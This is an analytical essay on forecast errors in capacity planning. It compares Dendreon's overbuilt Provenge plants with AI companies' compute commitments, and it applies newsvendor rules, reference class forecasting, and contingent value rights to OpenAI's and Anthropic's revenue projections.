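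The FDA delayed Provenge in 2007, even though its advisers had voted 13 to 4 in favor. In February 2010, while still waiting for approval, Dendreon had about $606 million in cash and investments and planned to spend $460 million that year (Xconomy, *Dendreon To Spend $460M on Provenge Push This Year*, 2010). The FDA approved the treatment in April, after a trial in which it extended median survival by 4.1 months.

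Sales of Dendreon's Provenge were $48.0 million in 2010. The company's New Jersey plant was running only 12 of its 48 workstations, and the FDA had not yet licensed the rest. Low sales could therefore have been due to too little capacity, too few patients or both.

Dendreon planned for a shortage of capacity. It forecast sales of $350 million to $400 million for 2011, about half in the last quarter. The investor blog SmithOnStocks calculated that the last quarter would need to bring in $188 million, more than seven times as much as a year earlier. The company also set out to increase its capacity tenfold, enough for sales of $1.2 billion or more, by finishing the New Jersey plant and opening others in Georgia and California. Starting up the American plants would cost about $90 million in 2011 alone, according to TraderPlanet.

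Dendreon sold convertible notes in January 2011 to pay for the expansion and a planned European plant. The sale, described in Fierce Biotech's *Dendreon announces pricing of $540 million convertible senior notes due 2016*, eventually totaled $620 million.

In August 2011, Dendreon withdrew its sales forecast for Provenge and blamed doctors' worries about getting insurers to pay. Its shares fell 60% before the market opened the next day. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Provenge Problems Plague Dendreon* (2011) reports that analyst Jonathan Aschoff thought the real problems were weak demand and a high price. Treatment cost $93,000 and was cumbersome to give. Fierce Pharma's *Dendreon's 2012 loss not as bad as expected* also blames the slow start of production and competition from Zytiga, a Johnson & Johnson pill.

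| Year | Provenge sales |
|---|---|
| 2010 | $48.0 million |
| 2011 | $213.5 million (forecast: $350–400 million) |
| 2012 | $325.3 million |
| 2013 | $283.7 million |

Dendreon's forecast for 2011 was 1.6 to 1.9 times its actual sales. That is an ordinary error for a drug, since more than half of the forecasts in the Austrian study were off by a factor of two. Dendreon got into so much trouble because it had borrowed to build capacity for $1.2 billion in annual sales, 3.7 times what it sold in its best year.

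A smaller expansion would have been enough. If capacity grows in proportion to workstations, at about $10 million of sales each, New Jersey's 48 could have handled about $480 million, more than Provenge ever sold in a year. Dendreon could have waited until New Jersey was full before opening plants in other parts of the country, though those plants would have made it easier to get cells to and from patients in time.

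In July 2012 Dendreon decided to cut more than 600 jobs and close its New Jersey plant, which it later sold to Novartis. Production costs were 77% of revenue, according to BioCentury's *Dendreon misses Street, restructures* (2012), leaving 23% to cover sales staff, research and interest. Dendreon lost $393.6 million in 2012, and by 2014 managers had concluded that cutting costs couldn't save the company.

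Dendreon filed for bankruptcy in November 2014 with more than $664 million in debts and $364.6 million in assets, Fox Business' *Drugmaker Dendreon files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection* reports. The company planned to look for a buyer, and if none made an acceptable offer, its lenders would exchange their notes for ownership. Shareholders stood to lose their entire investment. Dendreon's treatment stayed on the market throughout the bankruptcy.

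AI companies could repeat Dendreon's mistake if a chip shortage makes it hard to tell how much customers would really buy. They can use spare chips for research, whereas an idle Provenge plant was good for little else, but research doesn't itself bring in money to repay lenders.

### When a company books too little

Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was far too low, and it then had to find compute quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute and had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. According to the filing, as reported by Rijo, the loss came mainly from this compute and from $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

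The donation charges were larger than the loss, so Anthropic would have made an operating profit without them, even with the expensive compute. It would also have avoided the loss if the same compute had cost about 11% less. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much extra it paid, but "significantly more" suggests at least that much.

The loss is small compared with Dendreon's, and it came in a quarter when revenue grew 47%. Booking too little cost Anthropic much less than booking too much cost Dendreon, partly because Anthropic could still find chips. Drug makers usually can't rent a licensed factory for a few months, which is one reason Novo Nordisk ran short of Ozempic and Wegovy.

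Being able to buy late changes the newsvendor rule. If a company can always get extra compute at *p* times the long-term price, and that is less than the compute earns, running short costs it only the premium. It should then cover demand up to this percentile:

*(p − 1) ÷ p*

If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute booked in advance, the best commitment is the 33rd percentile of forecast demand, well below the 52nd that Anthropic's second-quarter margin implied. The company would plan for its booked compute to fall short in two cases out of three and buy the rest short-term. This works only if short-term compute is available when the company needs it. If demand surges for every AI company at once, it may not be available at any price, and customers may move to a rival that booked more.

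Nolan reports that Anthropic, by contrast, plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in data centers dedicated to its use. This will raise its margins if demand keeps growing, but leave it owing more if demand doesn't.

### Selling, delaying or canceling capacity

The newsvendor rule assumes that unused capacity is worthless. If a company can resell it for a fraction *s* of what it cost, the percentile rises to:

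*(r − 1) ÷ (r − s)*

If half the cost of unused compute can be recovered, the target rises from the 52nd to the 68th percentile when each dollar of compute brings in $2.08 of revenue, and from the 23rd to the 38th when it brings in $1.30.

Spare computing capacity looks easy to resell at the moment. SpaceX, which also trains its own AI models, rents Anthropic capacity in two clusters of data centers for $1.25 billion a month, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Anthropic's short-term purchases also show that buyers will pay more than the long-term price, so anyone with spare chips in 2026 could probably have resold them at a profit. But a company is most likely to have spare chips when demand for AI is weak, and its rivals will then have them too, so resale prices during a shortage are a poor guide to prices in a slump.

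Some contracts are easier to cancel. Either side can end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. According to AdValorem, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve termination rights or conditions that must still be met before they begin, such as suppliers raising money and finding sites. So about three-quarters of the total is firm, and some of the terms on the rest protect suppliers more than they protect Anthropic. A supplier could withdraw just when Anthropic needs the capacity most.

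Moerdler expects construction delays, canceled projects and changes in equipment orders to make OpenAI spend less than its contracts suggest, or spend it later. Suppliers usually deliver capacity in batches, and OpenAI starts paying for each batch when it goes into service. But Dendreon owed the full $620 million from the day it borrowed it, however slowly its plants filled up.

### Who would bear the loss

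If an AI company can't pay, its suppliers and their lenders lose first. OpenAI's plans show that the company's partners carry much of this risk. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash use through 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its planned compute spending had risen since February. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction.

Moerdler thinks the large cloud providers face limited risk from these contracts in the short term. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have many other customers who could use the same data centers. He is more worried about companies that specialize in renting out AI compute, which borrow at high interest rates and need customers to keep renewing. If the shortage ends, they could struggle to pay their debts even if OpenAI keeps paying for what it has already ordered.

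Anthropic's chip leases spread the risk further. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The first such company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The crypto news site Forkast puts the total at $71 billion, including a second deal of about $36 billion that was still preliminary. Lenders can accept a lower interest rate because they rely more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's.

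If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would recover what they could by leasing or selling the chips, and Broadcom would cover much of the rest. Broadcom helps make those chips, so it would probably have to pay the guarantee just as its own sales were falling. Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would also lose money on those shares. The outcome for Anthropic's shareholders would depend on whether the lenders agreed to take shares, as Dendreon's did.

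### When everyone builds for the same demand

The value of a company's spare capacity depends on how much compute there is in the world. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 25% in the three months after August 2026, equivalent to 2.4-fold a year. New capacity and revenue are growing at almost the same pace, so these figures aren't evidence of a glut yet.

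Amodei has made a rougher projection for the whole industry. He guessed that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and about three times as much each year after that, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. OpenAI's forecast of its own 2030 revenue and Goldman's forecast for Anthropic add up to only about $1.04 trillion. Amodei thinks the industry will earn trillions before 2030, so his projection fits his own view of demand but not the forecasts investors are using.

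A small change in the growth rate makes a large difference. If the amount built each year grows 2.5-fold, as chip sales have, the industry will build about 160 to 230 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of $1.6 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Construction can slow without anyone breaking a contract, because nobody has ordered most of those data centers yet. Companies that have signed long contracts at today's prices are the most exposed, since they would have to keep paying those prices while new rivals rented the same capacity for less.

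## Correcting a forecast with the record of past errors

A company can adjust a new forecast by how far similar past forecasts missed. British planners do this for roads and railways, and their projects have since finished close to budget on average. Drug companies use past trials to estimate a drug's chance of approval. When they disagree about its future sales, they sometimes agree that the buyer will pay more only if those sales occur. For AI, it is much harder to say which past cases are similar. Adjusting OpenAI's forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 gives anything from $130 billion to more than $1 trillion, depending on which cases are used.

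### Reference class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned their advice into a procedure for construction budgets:

1. Find a group of similar finished projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
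2. Work out how far each project missed its forecast, and arrange the misses from smallest to largest.
3. Place the new project in that range and adjust its forecast.

Flyvbjerg used 172 finished road projects. About 80% of them went over budget by 32% or less, so a planner who accepts a 20% risk of an overrun should add 32% to the estimate. Rail projects went over by more, so they need a larger addition.

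| Accepted risk of going over budget | Addition for a road | Addition for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

A government that pays for many projects can accept the 50% risk, but someone who can afford only one needs the larger addition.

The method was first used on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the railway figures instead, so it did not need to predict what would go wrong. It estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance.

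*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a longer version, in which the forecaster also guesses how the new project compares with others in its class, then shrinks that guess toward the class average, as in the correction for the selection effect.

### Whether it improved construction forecasts

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after that with 50 earlier public projects from a government review. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

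Park also looked at 68 American transport projects whose planners had not used the method. Only 53% of them stayed within budget, although American budgets are supposed to be large enough 70% of the time. Of the British projects, 62% stayed within budget, compared with a target of 50%.

The American figures suggest that the method explains only part of the British improvement. The American projects went over budget by 7.7% on average, far less than the 38% in the earlier British review. When Park raised the British budgets to the American 70% standard, the British projects came in 4.7% under budget. The two countries therefore differ by about 12 percentage points, while Britain's average overrun fell by 33 points over time.

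The method also left the spread of errors wide. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Adding a fixed percentage to every railway budget removes a bias, but it doesn't help predict which railways will go furthest over budget.

The British transport department applies the method only to costs, so Park's test provides little evidence about demand forecasts, which are closer to sales forecasts. Demand forecasts have been at least as inaccurate as cost forecasts. Flyvbjerg reports that, on average, railways carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast and roads carried 9.5% more traffic. As with drugs, the direction of the error depended on the type of project.

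People can also adapt to the correction. Planners who know that a reviewer will add 40% may submit a lower estimate, and Park notes that money set aside for overruns is more likely to be spent. Flyvbjerg expects the method to help little when planners misstate their figures on purpose, since they don't want accuracy. Kahneman told Park that the method should still work if an independent body does the checking. An investor can check a company's forecast without its agreement.

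### What drug companies do

Drug companies already use reference classes to estimate a drug's chance of passing trials. Suppose the invented drug, with forecast peak sales of $900 million, is about to enter Phase II. If 30% of similar drugs pass Phase II, 60% of those pass Phase III and 90% of those win approval, its chance of reaching the market is 16.2%, and its adjusted forecast is $146 million. The adjusted forecast rises to $486 million if the drug passes Phase II and $810 million if it passes Phase III.

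This discount seems to work for groups of drugs. In the study by Hattem and colleagues, the adjusted forecasts added up to roughly the drugs' actual sales. But the discount covers only the risk that a drug never reaches the market. Correcting for disappointing sales after launch would take a second adjustment, such as dividing by the Austrian median ratio of 1.33, which would cut $146 million to $110 million. AI models don't go through a fixed series of trials with known pass rates, so an investor who wants to discount an AI forecast for the risk of failure has to guess the probability.

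Drug companies also pay outsiders for forecasts. The consulting firm groupH has made dozens, mostly to help clients decide whether to continue developing a drug or to license one. An outside forecaster has no project of its own to protect, but it wants clients to hire it again.

Few people go back to check these forecasts, partly because the data behind them may be gone by the time a drug reaches peak sales, according to groupH's *How accurate are long term sales forecasts?*. groupH checked its own forecasts in *Long Term Forecasting Accuracy* (2017), which lists 48 projects since 2003, but it could compare only five with actual sales. Clients had abandoned 17 of the drugs, and many others were still in development.

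groupH rated four of the five forecasts about 85% accurate or better and the worst 70%. (A forecast is 85% accurate if it misses by 15% of actual sales.) If groupH's forecasts had been as unreliable as the Austrian ones, all five would have come within a factor of two only about one time in 60.

The test was easier than the Austrian one, however. All five drugs were in Phase III or already approved, and groupH often had to estimate actual sales as well as forecast them. It had forecast peak sales of $77 million for a kidney cancer drug in five European countries, but the only reported sales figure was $237 million worldwide. groupH assumed that 27% of this, or $64 million, came from the five countries. If the true share was 20%, the forecast was more than 60% too high.

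groupH's most accurate forecast was partly lucky. In 2005 it predicted that a drug for symptoms of multiple sclerosis would reach peak sales of €16.8 million in four countries, and sales in 2016 were €17.8 million. But the launch was four years late, patients took about half as many doses as expected, and the drug never went on sale in France. A higher price and sales in nine smaller countries made up the difference. Sales were still growing, so the peak may be higher. Even so, groupH came closer than stock analysts, who in 2010 expected between £50 million and £121 million, though for a larger territory.

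groupH sells forecasts, and it concludes that sales are very predictable "unless a trial fails or truly unexpected events happen". Those exceptions include much of what goes wrong with drugs. Its review also doesn't test whether keeping a record improves later forecasts, which would take a comparison of forecasts before and after, like Park's.

### Paying only if the sales arrive

Two companies that disagree about a forecast can still agree on a price. Suppose a seller thinks its drug has a 60% chance of passing $2 billion in sales, and the buyer thinks 10%. When the buyer promises to pay $10 if that happens, the seller expects to receive $6 on average, and the buyer expects to pay $1. Both would therefore prefer this promise to a $3 cash payment.

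When a company with many shareholders is sold, such a promise often takes the form of a contingent value right, which the buyer issues to each shareholder on top of the cash. *Contingent Value Rights in Pharma Deals*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists rights that pay out when a drug wins approval, sales reach a target, or a lawsuit ends in a certain way.

The French drug maker Sanofi bought the American company Genzyme in 2011. Genzyme was developing Lemtrada for multiple sclerosis and expected peak sales of $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year, while Sanofi expected about $700 million. Outside forecasts ranged from $500 million to $2 billion, according to The Pharma Letter's *Positive Ph II five-year results with Genzyme's alemtuzumab in MS patients*.

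Sanofi had offered $69 a share. In February 2011, the companies agreed on $74 plus a right worth up to $14. *Bridging the Value Gap* (Haggerty, 2022) sets out the terms.

| Condition | Payment per right |
|---|---|
| FDA approves Lemtrada by March 31, 2014 | $1 |
| Lemtrada sells $400 million within set periods after launch | $2 |
| Lemtrada sells $1.8 billion in four consecutive quarters | $3 ($4 if approval was late) |
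| Lemtrada sells $2.3 billion in four consecutive quarters | $4 |
| Lemtrada sells $2.8 billion in four consecutive quarters | $3 |
| Genzyme makes enough of two older drugs in 2011 | $1 |

Lemtrada would earn holders $13 if Genzyme's forecast was right and approval came on time, and $3 if Sanofi's forecast was right. Sanofi was therefore offering something that looked valuable to Genzyme but that Sanofi expected to cost little.

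Shareholders could sell the right on the stock market, so its price publicly reflected how much investors believed the forecast. The first price was about $2 (BioCentury, *Playing the CVR*, 2011). Analysts who expected sales of $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion, enough to trigger $10 of Lemtrada payments, valued the right at only $3.74 to $4.00 (Png, *Sanofi-aventis*, 2011).

A low price didn't necessarily mean a low forecast, because holders had to wait years and the FDA might refuse approval. If investors expected to wait eight years for the full $14 and valued money 10% less for each year of waiting, the payment would be worth about $6. A price of $2 would then imply at most a one-in-three chance of getting it. The price also reflected any extra discount investors wanted for taking the risk, so it is only a rough guide to what they believed.

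In September 2012, when the rights were trading at $1.40, Sanofi offered to buy back up to 30% of them at $1.50 to $1.75 each (BioCentury, *Genzyme CVR tradeoffs*, 2012). BioSpace's *Sanofi (France) Says to Buy CVRs for Up to $152 Million* interpreted the offer as a sign of growing confidence in Lemtrada. But the offer also made sense if Sanofi's view of the drug had not changed, because it could still have owed $3 per right if sales reached $700 million.

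The FDA at first refused to approve Lemtrada, and the price of the right fell from 82 cents to 25 cents, GEN reported. Approval came more than eight months after the deadline. Lemtrada's sales reached €474 million (about $535 million) in 2017 (Sanofi, 2018) and fell to €402 million the next year (Sanofi, 2019). Genzyme's forecast was about six times the 2017 figure, and Sanofi's lower forecast was 1.3 times that figure.

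Yet Sanofi told holders that Lemtrada had missed the $400 million target, because the contract counted only sales within set periods. The trustee for the rights holders sued in 2015, claiming that Sanofi had sent the FDA a poor application and then failed to support the drug. BioPharma Dive (2019) reports that Sanofi settled for $315 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Sanofi had a financial motive to miss the $400 million sales target. The buyback terms imply that about 289 million rights existed, so reaching the target would have cost Sanofi between $400 million and $580 million, depending on how many it had bought back. That is at least as much as the sales needed to reach the target. Tying a payment to a result can therefore change the result, especially when the side that owes the payment also controls the sales.

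### AI contracts that depend on revenue

OpenAI pays Microsoft, one of its main backers, a share of its revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap on these payments at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. Sacra reports that the payments end in 2030 at the latest. If the share is 20%, for example, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2026 and 2027 add up to $140 billion, so reaching the cap in 2028 would require revenue close to what OpenAI itself forecasts.

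Genzyme's shareholders stood to gain most from very high sales, but Microsoft gains nothing from OpenAI's additional revenue once its payments reach a cap. If OpenAI took in only $100 billion from 2026 through 2030, Microsoft would collect $20 billion at the same rate. The cap saves OpenAI a lot of money if its forecast is right and nothing if revenue stays low, so a company that believed its own forecast would bargain hard for a cap.

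Investors can also pay in stages, as a drug company does when it licenses a drug and owes more at each approval. Microsoft promised to invest "up to" $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia "up to" $10 billion. That wording allows for stages but doesn't show what would trigger later payments.

An option to cancel a compute contract protects the buyer if its forecast is wrong. Suppose capacity costs $10 billion and brings in $13 billion if the forecast is right, but only $6 billion if it is wrong. A company that is 60% sure of its forecast expects to gain $0.2 billion from a firm contract, and $1.4 billion if it can cancel for a $1 billion fee. It should pay up to $1.2 billion for the option. A company that is 90% sure should pay at most $0.3 billion.

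The amount a company pays for flexibility therefore indicates how much it doubts its forecast, provided suppliers are willing to sell it flexibility. About three-quarters of Anthropic's commitments are firm. That could mean Anthropic is confident in its forecast, or that suppliers didn't need to offer more flexible terms during a shortage.

### The Austrian record applied to $350 billion

OpenAI's $350 billion forecast for 2030 comes from the July presentation that Stan describes. Dividing that forecast by the forecast-to-actual ratios that Kossmeier and colleagues found for Austrian drugs gives a range of possible results.

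| Austrian forecasts | Share of drugs | Matching OpenAI revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| More than double actual sales | 37% | below $175 billion |
| Within a factor of two | 44% | $175 billion to $700 billion |
| Less than half of actual sales | 19% | above $700 billion |

The median ratio of 1.33 gives $263 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't a forecast of OpenAI's revenue.

The Austrian companies were predicting packages of a finished product over its first three years on the insurers' list, while OpenAI is predicting dollars more than four years ahead, partly from products that don't exist yet. The forecasts also had different purposes. The Austrian companies were asking one public insurance system to cover a drug. OpenAI prepared its presentation for a computing deal, in which a high forecast makes it look like a safer customer.

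The drugs also started with no sales in the Austrian system, whereas OpenAI has a run rate of about $50 billion. The worst Austrian forecast was 37.5 times actual sales. An error that large would put OpenAI's 2030 revenue at $9 billion, less than a fifth of what it earns now. Revenue above $700 billion in 2030 would require OpenAI to more than double its sales every year from 2026, and the Austrian data don't show that this has a 19% chance of happening.

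A figure corrected by a fixed ratio also rises in proportion to the forecast. When OpenAI raised its forecast for 2030 from $200 billion to $350 billion, dividing by 1.33 would have raised the corrected figure from $150 billion to $263 billion. The division doesn't make a forecast that far out better founded, and The Information, reporting an intermediate projection of $284 billion, asked how anyone could take such revenue forecasts seriously.

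The corrected forecast depends on which drugs in the Austrian study are used. The median ratio for drugs in markets with many new products leaves OpenAI's forecast almost unchanged at $357 billion, while the median for the other drugs lowers it to $163 billion. The first group seems more comparable to AI, which has many new products on the way, but it is unclear why that group's forecasts had a better record.

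### Choosing between reference classes

Technology companies are a more obvious reference class for OpenAI. Investors at Morgan Stanley start from how often companies have achieved a given growth rate in the past (the base rate) and update as results come in. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026) applies this method to an earlier OpenAI projection that revenue would grow 108% a year, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029.

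Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) calls that projection highly improbable by historical standards, though not unachievable. In OpenAI's favor, customers have adopted its products quickly, and companies that rely more on software and ideas than on physical assets have shown they can grow fast. But many disruptive inventions have appeared since 1950, and most of the fastest-growing companies grew that fast by buying other companies. Morgan Stanley is a lead bank on OpenAI's planned listing, so it had little to gain from doubting the forecast.

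Early results can move an estimate far from the base rate. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose 2% of comparable companies grow as fast as OpenAI projected, and that 80% of those companies but only 5% of the others would be far ahead of schedule after two years. Out of 1,000 companies, 16 of the 20 fast growers would be ahead, along with 49 of the other 980. A company that is ahead would therefore have about a 25% chance of being a fast grower, up from 2%, though this result depends heavily on the 5%. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, well ahead of the $16 billion that steady growth of 108% would have given it.

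The table applies several classes to OpenAI's 2030 revenue. The last row does not use OpenAI's forecast and shows what revenue would be if it grew from $35 billion at 39% a year, the pace at which Tesla and Meta went from $10 billion to $100 billion.

| Past cases | Ratio or growth rate | OpenAI's 2030 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All the Austrian drugs | median ratio 1.33 | $263 billion |
| Austrian drugs in markets with many new products | median ratio 0.98 | $357 billion |
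| Other Austrian drugs | median ratio 2.15 | $163 billion |
| OpenAI's earlier forecast for 2026 | ratio 0.86 | $407 billion |
| Anthropic's November 2025 forecast for 2026 | ratio 0.28 | $1.25 trillion |
| Tesla and Meta | 39% a year | $130 billion |

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman advised using several reference classes. If their answers roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster needs to think more. Here the highest answer is almost ten times the lowest.

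One way to choose a class is to check how each would have done a year earlier. Growth of 39% would have taken OpenAI from $13 billion in 2025 to $18 billion in 2026, about half of what it now expects. The growth class's forecasts therefore seem too low, even though the class contains only great successes. The AI companies' own forecasts come from the same market as OpenAI's, but each row in the table is a single case, and both rows cover a year when demand jumped. Dividing by 0.28 assumes another jump as large as the one in early 2026.

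Perhaps no reference class is close enough to AI for reference class forecasting to work. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) considers the method unusable for designs radically different from past ones. Flyvbjerg is less strict, but accepts that precedents are hard to find for unfamiliar technology and that the method can miss outcomes outside all past experience.

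How much weight each class deserves also depends on who is using the forecast. A lender loses money if OpenAI's revenue is $130 billion and gains nothing extra if it is $1.25 trillion, so it should care most about the low estimates. A lender that wanted a figure OpenAI had an 80% chance of reaching would get less than $175 billion from the Austrian record. Britain usually applies the same 80% standard to local transport budgets. A shareholder also gains from high outcomes, so it can reasonably give them more weight.
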